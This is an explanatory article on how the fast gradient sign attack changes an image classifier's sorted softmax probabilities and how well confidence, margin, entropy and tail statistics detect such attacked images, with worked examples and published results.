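# Softmax confidence profiles as a signal of FGSM-attacked images

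## What are FGSM, a softmax profile and a detection score?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed set of classes such as "cat", "truck" or "ship". An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is one of the simplest ways to make one. A classifier also assigns a probability to every class, and FGSM often changes the spread of those probabilities as well as the predicted class. Since about 2016, researchers have tried to detect adversarial examples by flagging images whose probabilities look unusual for a clean image.

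### From logits to a sorted profile

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit. Logits have no fixed scale and may be negative. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, pᵢ is the probability of that class, and the sum runs over all classes. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves them unchanged. If one class's logit is one unit higher than another's, its probability is about 2.7 times as large.

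Suppose a model with four classes produces the logits ship 1, cat 4, truck 0 and dog 3. Their exponentials are about 2.7, 54.6, 1 and 20.1, which sum to 78.4. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.035 for ship, 0.696 for cat, 0.013 for truck and 0.256 for dog. The sorted softmax profile lists these values from largest to smallest: 0.696, 0.256, 0.035, 0.013. Its first entry is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), often called the model's confidence. Other statistics, such as the gap between the first two entries or the entropy, are computed from the same list.

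Sorting removes the class names. An attacked cat image that the model classifies as a dog with a softmax output of 0.696 can have exactly the same profile as the clean cat image above, so any trace of the attack must be in the pattern of the sorted values. Softmax outputs sum to one by construction, but the formula doesn't guarantee that predictions made at 0.696 are right about 70% of the time.

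### One step along the gradient

FGSM comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The whole attack fits on one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The original image x is a list of pixel values, x′ is the attacked version, y is the correct label, and θ is the network's trained weights. J is the loss, which training reduces and which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓ J holds one number for each pixel value: how fast the loss would rise if that value went up. The sign function keeps only the direction of each number (+1 or −1, or 0 where the gradient is zero). FGSM multiplies these signs by the perturbation size ε and adds the result to x, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss.

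FGSM also has a targeted version, in which the attacker replaces y with a chosen wrong label and steps in the direction that lowers the loss for that label. Paul and Zuzak (2026) write this version with a minus sign in *AdvScan*.

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many classifiers rescale this to the range from 0 to 1. With ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, a colour value may move by at most 8 of its 255 levels. FGSM would turn a value of 120 into 112 or 128, but it could raise a value of 250 only to 255, because attacks clip the result to the valid range. This budget is a common choice, and *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses it for every attack in its tests that takes a budget. Some papers write ε = 8 to mean 8/255, so older figures need converting before they are compared. The choice of ε also depends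 on the dataset. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25, about eight times as large, arguing that people can still read such images without difficulty.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why a change of 8 levels can fool a classifier. Such a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, changing every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by ε·m·n. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel value changes by more than ε. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so with ε = 8/255 and m = 0.01 the shift is about 0.96. If the weights describe the difference between "dog" and "cat", that is nearly the one-unit lead of cat over dog in the example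 above. Random noise of the same size shifts the total much less, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

For a linear two-class model, such as logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst perturbation that the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this on the task of telling 3s from 7s, where FGSM raised a logistic regression model's error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. For a deep network, FGSM only approximates the worst perturbation, because it uses the gradient of the loss at the original image, and the direction of steepest increase may have changed by the time the pixels have moved a full ε.

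### Repeating the step

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to the limit. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a colour value of 120 might go to 122, then 124, then back to 122, and finish anywhere between 112 and 128. Attackers usually start from a random point inside the allowed range. Detection studies also often mention the basic iterative method, which is almost the same attack without the random start.

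Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack among those that rely on gradients alone. They restarted it from as many as 100,000 random points around a single image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggested that other such attacks would rarely do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained to resist attacks, classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, but 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, both at an ε of 8/255. Accuracy falls further in a network without such training. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (January 2026) reports that a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 81.48% to 17.09% under FGSM and to 2.00% under ten-step PGD, though at a large ε of 0.1.

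By current standards, FGSM is a weak attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses, warns that FGSM "should never be used as the only attack in an evaluation". One reason is gradient masking, in which a lightly defended network's local gradients can point in useless directions, so a one-step attack fails even though the network is as vulnerable as before. Similarly, when Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM images with a large ε, the networks learned to handle that narrow set of images but showed no robustness to PGD.

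FGSM is still used because it takes little compute, about one forward and one backward pass through the network. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes this in choosing it as a basic robustness test. Single gradient-sign steps are also still used in training. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) found that the better one-step methods roughly match a strong form of PGD training on CIFAR-10 in a third to a half of the time. However, FGSM is an easy test for a detector to pass.

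### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

A detector computes a score for each image and flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold. A simple score is one minus the MSP, so it is high when the model's confidence is low. The true positive rate is the share of attacked images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

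The threshold can be set using clean images alone. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) set it at the 95th percentile of the scores of clean calibration images, so that about 5% of clean inputs would trigger a false alarm. On fresh test images, the false alarm rate was between 5.1% and 5.6%.

Most studies report the AUROC to compare scores without choosing a threshold. This is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image scores above a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three clean images score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50, and three attacked ones score 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70. The attacked image scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A threshold of 0.4 would catch two of the three attacks and falsely flag one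 of the three clean images.

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that the score ranks images the wrong way round. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, treated low MSP as the sign of an attack and measured an AUROC of 0.023 against PGD at ε = 8/255, because the model was almost always more confident on attacked images than on clean ones. Reversing the rule would give 0.977 on that test. But the reversed rule would do worse than guessing against any attack that lowers confidence, and a defender does not know in advance which kind of attack to expect.

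AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no operator would tolerate, so it can hide poor performance at a usable threshold. In one test by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, a second network trained to check the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.645 on CIFAR-10, but at a false positive rate of 5% it caught only 2.7% of the attacks, fewer than the 5% that flagging images at random would have caught. AUROC also doesn't account for how rare attacks are, as *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) points out. If 10 images in 10,000 are attacked, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% raises about 500 false alarms to catch nine attacks.

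### What counts as a detection

A defense, in the narrow sense, tries to classify the attacked image correctly, while a detector only has to reject it. But the word "detection" refers to different tasks in different studies, so the same image can count as a correct detection in one and a mistake in another.

| Image | Detecting any perturbed image | Detecting successful attacks | Detecting wrong predictions |
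|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, classified correctly | leave alone | leave alone | leave alone |
| Clean, misclassified | leave alone | leave alone | flag |
| Perturbed, still classified correctly | flag | not counted | leave alone |
| Perturbed, correct before and wrong now | flag | flag | flag |

Results can depend on whether a study includes every perturbed image or only successful attacks. In the ResNet-50 test above, the classifier still labelled about 17 in every 100 images correctly after FGSM. The detector is expected to flag these images if the study includes every perturbed image, but they are excluded if it includes only successful attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep only images that the classifier got right before the attack and assigned to the attacker's chosen class afterwards. Hendrycks and Gimpel use a stricter filter, keeping an attacked image only if its target class receives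 more than 50% of the probability. This filter can bias a study of softmax profiles because it selects images by the first entry of the profile.

Detecting wrong predictions is a separate problem from detecting attacks, because it includes errors from any cause, whether an attacker or a blurry photograph. MSP detects errors well on clean data, but that is no evidence that it can detect attacks. Across 14 CIFAR-10 networks, Kalita and Singh found that MSP separated correct from incorrect predictions on clean images with an AUROC of 0.920, but separated clean images from PGD-attacked ones, at the small budget of 2/255, with an AUROC of 0.370.

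Results from different studies are seldom comparable, even when the task is the same. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a 2021 review, ranked detectors with up to five stars because their published accuracies came from different models, datasets and attacks.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Plain FGSM and plain PGD use only the classifier's loss, so they don't account for any detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call an attacker who doesn't account for the detector "zero-knowledge". A "perfect-knowledge" attacker has the detector's design and parameters and tries to fool both the classifier and the detector. A "limited-knowledge" attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, trains a copy on other data, and attacks the copy, hoping the resulting images will also fool the original.

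An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the detector. The attacker usually adds the detector's score to the loss and follows the gradient of the sum. Against a detector that flags low confidence, the attacker optimizes for a wrong label with a high probability. *AEGIS* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks can keep confidence high, whereas early confidence-based detectors assumed that attacks lower it.

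Attacks that evade the detector may change fewer predictions. Kalita and Singh tested a detector that checks whether a prediction survives mild edits such as blurring and JPEG compression. At ε = 4/255, PGD aimed only at the classifier changed 98% of predictions, and the detector separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.81. When the attack put heavy weight on surviving the edits, the AUROC fell to 0.09, but only 6% of the attacks changed the prediction. The choice of task matters here too, because most of the images in that set were perturbed but harmless, and the detector's score still separated correct from incorrect predictions on it with an AUROC of 0.86.

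The US standards agency, NIST (2025), says that defenses need testing against strong adaptive attacks. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt large claims about detectors. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a robust detector for perturbations up to ε can be turned into a classifier that is similarly robust up to ε/2, though far too slow for practical use. Tramèr applied this result to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time.

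## How does one gradient-sign step change the sorted softmax output?

The softmax profile depends only on the logits, so predicting how it changes requires estimating how far FGSM's pixel changes move each logit. For a small step, the gradients of the logits give these movements, and the new profile depends mostly on the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes.

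### The gap between two logits

The usual training loss is J = −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the image is a weighted sum over the wrong classes:

∇ₓJ = Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ (∇ₓzᵢ − ∇ₓz_y)

Each term points in the direction that increases the score of wrong class i fastest relative to the correct class's score. The weight pᵢ is the probability the model already gives to class i, so the most likely wrong class has the most influence on the attack's direction.

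Suppose that one rival class r holds nearly all of the probability outside the correct class. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) calls this a common assumption in the field for images near a decision boundary, the border in pixel space where the predicted class changes. Write g = z_y − z_r for the gap. The loss gradient is then roughly −p_r ∇ₓg, and the sign function discards the factor p_r. FGSM moves each pixel value by ε against the sign of the gap's gradient, so every pixel's contribution reduces the gap:

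g(x′) ≈ g(x) − ε · ‖∇ₓg‖₁

The L1 norm ‖∇ₓg‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The gap reaches zero, and the label flips, near

ε* ≈ g(x) / ‖∇ₓg‖₁

In the linear cat-and-dog model from the previous section, the norm is about 30.7, so a gap of one unit closes at ε ≈ 0.033.

Because the sign function discards p_r, the step is the same size for an image classified with 99.99% confidence as for one classified with 60%. If several rivals share the remaining probability, the signs are a compromise between them, and each gap closes more slowly than the L1 norm of its gradient would allow.

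Outside the study of attacks, *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* (2021) also uses the ratio of gap to gradient, under the name "gradient-normalized margin", as a first-order estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017), Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues derived the same kind of flip point for a variant of FGSM that follows the gradient itself instead of its signs. They divided the gap for each wrong class by the rate at which it closes, then took the smallest result.

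### A linear example with five classes

In a hypothetical model with five classes, A to E, an image of class A has clean logits of 6, 2, 1, 0 and −1. These logits change at rates of −20, 12, 4, 0 and −4 per unit of ε along the FGSM direction. The gap between A and B is 4 and closes at a rate of 32, so the predicted label should flip from A to B at ε = 4/32 = 0.125.

| ε | Logits of A, B, C, D, E | Sorted softmax profile |
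|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 2, 1, 0, −1 | A 0.972, B 0.018, C 0.007, D 0.002, E 0.001 |
| 0.125 | 3.5, 3.5, 1.5, 0, −1.5 | A and B 0.460 each, C 0.062, D 0.014, E 0.003 |
| 0.25 | 1, 5, 2, 0, −2 | B 0.930, C 0.046, A 0.017, D 0.006, E 0.001 |

As ε increases, the sorted softmax profile flattens until the image reaches the decision boundary, then sharpens again. At ε = 0.25 the model predicts the wrong class with 93% confidence, and the sorted values look much like those of the clean image. By ε ≈ 0.34 class B reaches 0.972, the same confidence that class A had on the clean image.

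This is a problem for a detector that flags low confidence. With a threshold of 0.9, it would flag the image at ε = 0.05, where the top probability is 0.891 and the label is still right, but miss the wrong label at ε = 0.25. The profile is flat on both sides of the label flip, so a low MSP indicates that the image is close to some boundary, but not which side it is on.

With only two classes, the profile at twice the flip point would exactly match the original, with the class names swapped. Here class C also gains on A, so the top value at 0.25 is 0.930 rather than 0.972.

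The softmax profile also depends on the scale of the logits. If all the logits and rates in the example were twice as large, the gap and its gradient would both double, so the label would still flip at ε = 0.125. But the top probabilities at the three values of ε would be 0.9996, 0.495 and 0.997. The flat stretch therefore covers less of the path when a network has larger logits, even though the network is no harder to fool.

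A wide gap therefore does not guarantee safety. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes closing the gap as the primary effect of an attack. Its analysis predicts that networks with large gaps on clean data are the most vulnerable, because the change in the gap grows with the square of its original size.

### How many images flip at a small ε

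The flip point differs from image to image. To estimate how many images flip at a given ε, Cubuk and colleagues replaced each image's rate with the average over the dataset. With this approximation, an image flips if the gap between its two largest logits is below a cutoff proportional to ε, so the share of flipped images follows from the distribution of gaps.

A deliberately crude model of the gaps between logits treats the logits as independent draws from the same distribution. Under this model, the chance that the two largest logits lie within a small distance t of each other is proportional to t. For the largest and third largest, it is proportional to t², and the power is higher for lower ranks. If 2% of images have a gap below 0.1 between the top two, about 4% should have one below 0.2. Near-ties with the top class are therefore fairly common for the second class but rare for lower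 ones, and the number of flips should grow roughly in proportion to ε.

In trained networks, the density of gaps between the two largest logits stayed roughly level as the gap approached zero, as the model predicts, but the exponents for lower ranks were often not whole numbers. In more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with ε below 50 on the 0 to 255 scale, the second-ranked class was the first whose logit reached that of the top class. For FGSM and PGD across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large photograph dataset with 1,000 classes), the drop in accuracy grew as a power of ε, with exponents between 0.9 and 1.3, where an exponent of 1 means that doubling ε doubles the drop.

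At ε = 0.2 on the 0 to 255 scale, every ImageNet model that Cubuk and colleagues tested lost between 10% and 25% of its accuracy. That step is a fifth of a gray level, too small a change to store in an ordinary 8-bit image, which has 256 levels. Networks trained on single-step attacks did much better at large ε but not appreciably better at ε = 0.2. The accuracy loss levels off at large ε because few correctly classified images remain.

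They also changed the gaps directly, by adding a term to the training loss that rewards confident outputs. On MNIST, this left fewer images with small gaps and raised accuracy under attack. But accuracy did not improve significantly against attacks computed on a separate copy of the network, which suggests that the earlier improvement came partly from gradient masking.

### Why a long step misses its mark

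*Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) shows that an FGSM step on one linear layer followed by softmax never lowers the loss. This holds for every positive ε because the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs (units that output zero whenever their input is negative), the proof needs ε to be small enough that no hidden unit switches on or off during the step.

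A deep network has many such switches, and together they make the logits curve. Adding the next term of the expansion shows the effect on the gap:

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇ₓg · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the perturbation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the gap. The linear term grows with ε and the curvature term with ε². If curvature cancels 10% of the predicted change at one gray level, it cancels 80% at eight by the same formula. By then the gradient has also changed sign for some pixels, and moving those pixels further in the same direction widens the gap again. *Neural Expansion* (2026) adds these corrections to the formula for the flip point. The numerator becomes the gap plus the difference between the two logits' remainders, which are the parts of their change that the linear estimate leaves out.

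Early tests supported the linear estimate. Goodfellow and colleagues traced the ten logits of an MNIST network as ε varied and found that they followed nearly straight segments and that the wrong classifications were stable over a wide range of ε. Cubuk and colleagues compared predicted and actual flip points for the whole MNIST test set and found close agreement when the flip point was small.

Larger networks depart from the linear prediction at much smaller steps. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured this for networks trained on natural photographs in *How Local Is Local Enough?*. Along random directions, the typical network's response differed from the prediction by more than 10% before the change reached a third of a gray level. Their closest test to FGSM used ODIN, a method for recognizing images unlike the training data. ODIN takes one gradient-sign step to change the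 log of a softened version of the MSP. With a step of 0.357 gray levels, this score moved in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images, but in the median image it moved by 31% to 64% of the predicted amount, depending on the network and image set. An FGSM step at 8/255 is more than 22 times as large.

Szymkowiak and colleagues also tested DeepFool, an attack that steps 2% farther than the linear estimate of the distance to the nearest boundary. The first step would flip every image if the estimate were exact, but it flipped 8.5% to 39.4% of them across four ImageNet classifiers, although the gap typically closed by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount. So the formula g/‖∇ₓg‖₁ is a reasonable guide to which images flip early, but it tends to underestimate the ε required.

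Training on FGSM images can make the loss surface extremely curved. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) examined a network that had overfitted to attacks of one fixed size. Its accuracy along the FGSM direction fell sharply at ε = 2/255 and was high again at 6/255. They track this overfitting with the cosine between the input gradients before and after the step. The cosine stays steady while the loss surface is nearly linear and drops toward zero once the network overfits.

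Some images recover their correct label in ordinary networks as well. *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (Pan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019) shows a CIFAR-10 frog that a network labels a deer at ε = 0.1 and a frog again at 0.2. The paper also reports an entropy that rises and then falls as ε grows. This entropy measures how misclassified images are distributed among the wrong classes, so it is no evidence about whether any one image's softmax profile flattens and then sharpens, as the profile in the five-class example does.

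### Measured profiles on ImageNet

Sen and Dasgupta (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models*, list the five largest confidences from three standard networks for four ImageNet photographs of fish, before and after FGSM. They set ε to 0.02 and describe this as a change of about one gray level. On a 0 to 1 pixel scale, 0.02 would be about five gray levels, so they apparently applied the change after the networks' usual rescaling of pixel values.

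| Network | True class | Clean confidence in true class | Top class after FGSM | Five largest confidences after FGSM | Rank of true class after FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | tench | 0.982 | coho | 0.668, 0.280, 0.032, 0.013, 0.007 | 4 |
| ResNet-34 | goldfish | 0.998 | barracouta | 0.589, 0.139, 0.095, 0.046, 0.043 | below 5 |
| ResNet-34 | great white shark | 0.986 | dugong | 0.266, 0.258, 0.058, 0.054, 0.030 | 4 |
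| ResNet-34 | tiger shark | 0.912 | otter | 0.246, 0.167, 0.154, 0.108, 0.057 | below 5 |
| GoogLeNet | tench | 0.983 | coho | 0.265, 0.212, 0.128, 0.022, 0.015 | 2 |
| GoogLeNet | goldfish | 0.962 | goldfish | 0.055, 0.031, 0.022, 0.013, 0.012 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | great white shark | 0.819 | weasel | 0.188, 0.149, 0.140, 0.061, 0.040 | below 5 |
| GoogLeNet | tiger shark | 0.348 | platypus | 0.545, 0.034, 0.027, 0.014, 0.013 | below 5 |
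| DenseNet-161 | tench | 0.999 | coho | 0.679, 0.165, 0.047, 0.037, 0.027 | 2 |
| DenseNet-161 | goldfish | 1.000 | barracouta | 0.714, 0.136, 0.067, 0.065, 0.014 | 5 |
| DenseNet-161 | great white shark | 0.949 | sea lion | 0.483, 0.439, 0.026, 0.010, 0.002 | below 5 |
| DenseNet-161 | tiger shark | 0.993 | great white shark | 0.903, 0.061, 0.006, 0.006, 0.006 | 4 |

The attack lowered the top confidence in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was the tiger shark image in GoogLeNet, which was more confident in the wrong label, platypus, after the attack than it had been in the correct one before. In ResNet-34 and DenseNet-161, every attacked image has a lower top confidence than every clean one, which would make detection look easy, but the comparison covers only four pictures. The predicted label also changed in 11 cases. The chapter's text counts all 12 as misclassified, but its figures show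 that GoogLeNet still ranked goldfish first, at 0.055.

DenseNet-161's output for the tiger shark resembles the last row of the five-class example. The log of the ratio of two softmax probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so these figures put the tiger shark's logit about 5.4 above the great white shark's before the step and about 5.0 below it afterward. If the step was one gray level, the difference changed at an average rate of roughly 2,650 per unit of ε, about 80 times as fast as in the example. At that rate, an image can pass through the flat stretch in a fraction of a gray level.

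For the great white shark image, the same network's top two softmax values are nearly tied, at 0.483 and 0.439, as in the middle row. Both belong to wrong classes, sea lion and dugong. The correct class has dropped out of the top five, with a logit more than 5 units below the top class's. A flat profile can thus come from a boundary between two wrong classes, well beyond the boundary the attack crossed first.

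GoogLeNet's goldfish fits the picture of a single rival class least well. Its five largest confidences add up to only 0.13, so the other 995 classes share 87% of the probability. With so many classes, a step can raise hundreds of small logits at once. The final label also often differs from the original runner-up. Only three of the 11 changed labels clearly went to the class that was second on the clean image, and two more went to a class tied for second to four decimal places. This is compatible with the 95% that Cubuk and colleagues found, because they counted which class caught up first, and another may overtake it before the step ends.

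Across the full image set, the correct class often stayed near the top of the ranking. Sen and Dasgupta report that, at the same ε, ResNet-34's top choice was wrong for 93.6% of images, compared with 19.1% without an attack. The correct class was still among the top five for about 39% of all images. Raising ε from 0.02 to 0.10 increased the top-choice error rate only to 96.9%.

Amirian, Schwenker and Stadelmann (2022), in *Trace and Detect Adversarial Attacks on CNNs using Feature Response Maps*, ran FGSM against VGG19 on a much larger sample of 50,014 ImageNet images and changed the prediction for 92.5% of them. They give averages but no individual profiles, and they don't state ε. After a successful attack, the correct class had an average probability of 0.022 and the predicted class 0.588, which left 39% for the other classes. An average of 0.588 could come from profiles that all look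 alike, or from an even mix of flat ones with a top probability near 0.25 and sharp ones near 0.93. The table above contains both flat and sharp profiles, which makes a mix more likely. This matters for a detector because a mix would include many attacked images with an unremarkable top confidence.

Large steps on simpler datasets produce mostly sharp profiles. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked MNIST images at ε = 0.25, a linear softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of them, with an average confidence of 79.3% in its wrong answers. A deeper network misclassified fewer images (89.4%), but its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%.

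They linked this overconfidence to linear behavior and tested a network without that behavior, whose units respond only to images close to a stored pattern. FGSM still caused errors on 55.4% of images, but the average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images, so low confidence would have been a good warning sign for that model. In standard networks, stronger attacks usually push the image further past the decision boundary. In *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Corbino (2026) attacked a picture of peppers with PGD at ε = 16/255, and SqueezeNet, a small network, went from 41% confidence in "bell pepper" to nearly 100% in "maraca".

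## Which statistics describe the profile, and what does each one measure?

A detector has to reduce the sorted softmax profile to a score, and AUROC depends only on how that score ranks images. Two statistics with different formulas therefore make the same detector if they always rank images in the same order. This also holds if their orders are always exactly reversed, because changing the sign of one statistic makes the orders match.

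The sorted probabilities of the K classes are q₁ ≥ q₂ ≥ … ≥ q_K. The table gives seven statistics for the three profiles in the earlier five-class example: those of the clean image, the image at the decision boundary, and the image after a successful attack.

| Statistic | Formula | Clean | Boundary | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | q₁ | 0.972 | 0.460 | 0.930 |
| Probability margin | q₁ − q₂ | 0.955 | 0 | 0.883 |
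| Entropy (nats) | −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| KL divergence from uniform | Σ qᵢ ln(K·qᵢ) | 1.46 | 0.64 | 1.29 |
| Tail mass beyond rank 2 | q₃ + … + q_K | 0.010 | 0.079 | 0.024 |
| Tail entropy | entropy of q₂, …, q_K, rescaled to sum to one | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Local irregularity | sum of absolute second differences of ln q₁, …, ln q_K | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |

### What the common statistics measure

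MSP uses only the first entry of the profile, the probability margin uses the first two, and entropy uses all of them. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. Raising e to the entropy gives the effective number of classes, which is the number of equally likely classes that would have the same entropy. In the example, this number is 1.2 for the clean image, 2.6 at the boundary and 1.4 after the attack.

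The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. When the second distribution is uniform, the divergence equals ln K minus the entropy of the first, where K is the number of classes. Because ln K is constant for a given classifier, this divergence ranks images in exactly the reverse order of entropy. Hendrycks and Gimpel used it alongside MSP to describe the softmax outputs of attacked images, and an entropy threshold would have flagged the same images as a threshold on this divergence.

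*Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) divides entropy by ln K so that it runs from 0 to 1, and replaces MSP with the "variation ratio", which is one minus MSP. Neither change affects the ranking. The networks in the paper label every pixel of a street scene, so the paper averages entropy, variation ratio and margin over the image and gives a trained detector all three averages, together with the average probability of each class. Such a detector can pick up combinations of values that a threshold on any single statistic would miss.

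Lemarchant, Li and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers* that a finely tuned perturbation may leave the correct class and its closest rival with almost the same probability, which would raise entropy, as in the table's boundary profile. But FGSM doesn't stop at the boundary, and the attacked profile has only a third of the boundary profile's entropy. Whether entropy rises or falls also depends on the attack. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) compared correctly classified images with successful attacks on them at ε = 8/255, and found that FGSM shifted entropy upward while PGD shifted it downward.

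### When the rankings differ

With two classes, the MSP, margin and entropy all rank images by confidence in the same order, so they give the same AUROC. If the MSP is m, the margin is 2m − 1, which rises with m, and the entropy is −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m), which falls as m rises from 0.5 to 1.

With more classes, entropy splits into two parts:

entropy = h(q₁) + (1 − q₁) · (tail entropy)

Here h(q₁) is the two-class entropy just given, with m = q₁. The tail entropy measures how evenly the remaining probability is spread over the other classes, and it can lie anywhere from almost 0 to ln(K − 1) if the MSP is at least 0.5. Two profiles with the same MSP can therefore have very different entropies. For example, suppose a model with 1,000 classes has an MSP of 0.5. If one other class has the remaining half, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the other 999 classes share it equally, the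 entropy is 0.69 + 0.5 × ln 999, or 4.15 nats.

Entropy can also rank two images in the opposite order from MSP and margin. An image with an MSP of 0.8 and the rest spread evenly over 999 classes has an entropy of 1.88 nats, so it ranks as more suspicious than a 50–50 tie between two classes by entropy, but less suspicious by MSP and margin. The possible range of entropy narrows as confidence rises, and at an MSP of 0.99 it runs from 0.06 to 0.13 nats. Reversals are still possible at that level, because an image with an MSP of 0.98 and a single rival class has an entropy of 0.10 nats, which is below the 0.13 that an image with an MSP of 0.99 can reach.

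Margin and entropy can disagree, as two attacked photographs from Sen and Dasgupta's ImageNet tests show. The great white shark in DenseNet-161 and the goldfish in GoogLeNet have nearly equal margins, 0.044 and 0.024. The published top-five values give only bounds on the entropies, but they place the shark's between about 1.1 and 1.3 nats and the goldfish's above 4. A margin threshold would treat the two images almost alike, although the shark's probability is split mostly between two classes and the goldfish's is spread over hundreds.

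MSP and entropy are two members of a single family, the Rényi entropies, which Schweighofer and colleagues review:

H_α = ln(Σ qᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

Rényi entropy becomes ordinary entropy as α approaches 1. As α grows without limit, it becomes −ln q₁, which ranks images as MSP does. Larger values of α give less weight to small probabilities. For the two profiles with an MSP of 0.5, the difference is 3.45 nats in ordinary entropy, 0.69 at α = 2 and zero in the limit. Choosing between MSP and entropy therefore partly means deciding how much the low-ranked classes should count. A low α should help if FGSM raises hundreds of small logits at once, but if FGSM mainly swaps two classes, the terms for the low-ranked classes mostly add noise.

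### What the margin leaves out

A small margin may not involve the correct class, as in the shark's near-tie between two wrong classes. The runner-up on a clean image also may not be the class that an attack produces. *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks* (2022) reports that the clean image's runner-up became the new label in 41.10% of cases for untargeted FGSM against ResNet-50. The figure was 65.79% for DeepFool, which moves the image toward the nearest decision boundary.

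Tail mass beyond rank r is the total probability of all classes ranked below r. With r = 1, it is one minus MSP. With r = 2, it equals 1 + margin − 2 × MSP, so it adds no information to a detector that already combines MSP and margin. Larger values of r add information. Beyond rank 5, the shark's profile has a tail mass of 0.040 and the goldfish's 0.867. Tail mass doesn't depend on how the probability is divided within the tail, so a value of 0.04 could be eight classes with 0.005 each or hundreds with almost nothing each.

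### Does the shape of the tail help?

Tail entropy measures how evenly the leftover probability is divided among the classes other than the top one. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Pang, Du and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as "non-maximal entropy" and flagged images with low values, where a few classes held most of the leftover probability. In the five-class example, it falls only from 0.95 to 0.89 after the attack.

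The tests of tail entropy used a ResNet-32 and included only successful attacks. Against FGSM on CIFAR-10, tail entropy had an AUROC of 0.669, compared with 0.715 for low confidence. On MNIST, the figures were 0.668 and 0.797. The shape of the tail therefore gave some evidence of an attack, but less than the first entry of the profile.

Tail entropy detected the basic iterative method on CIFAR-10 better than low confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.646 compared with 0.000. But against an attack that changes only a few pixels, low confidence scored 0.992 and tail entropy scored 0.273, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A detector can't just switch to tail entropy when confidence fails, because the direction of the tail signal also varies between attacks.

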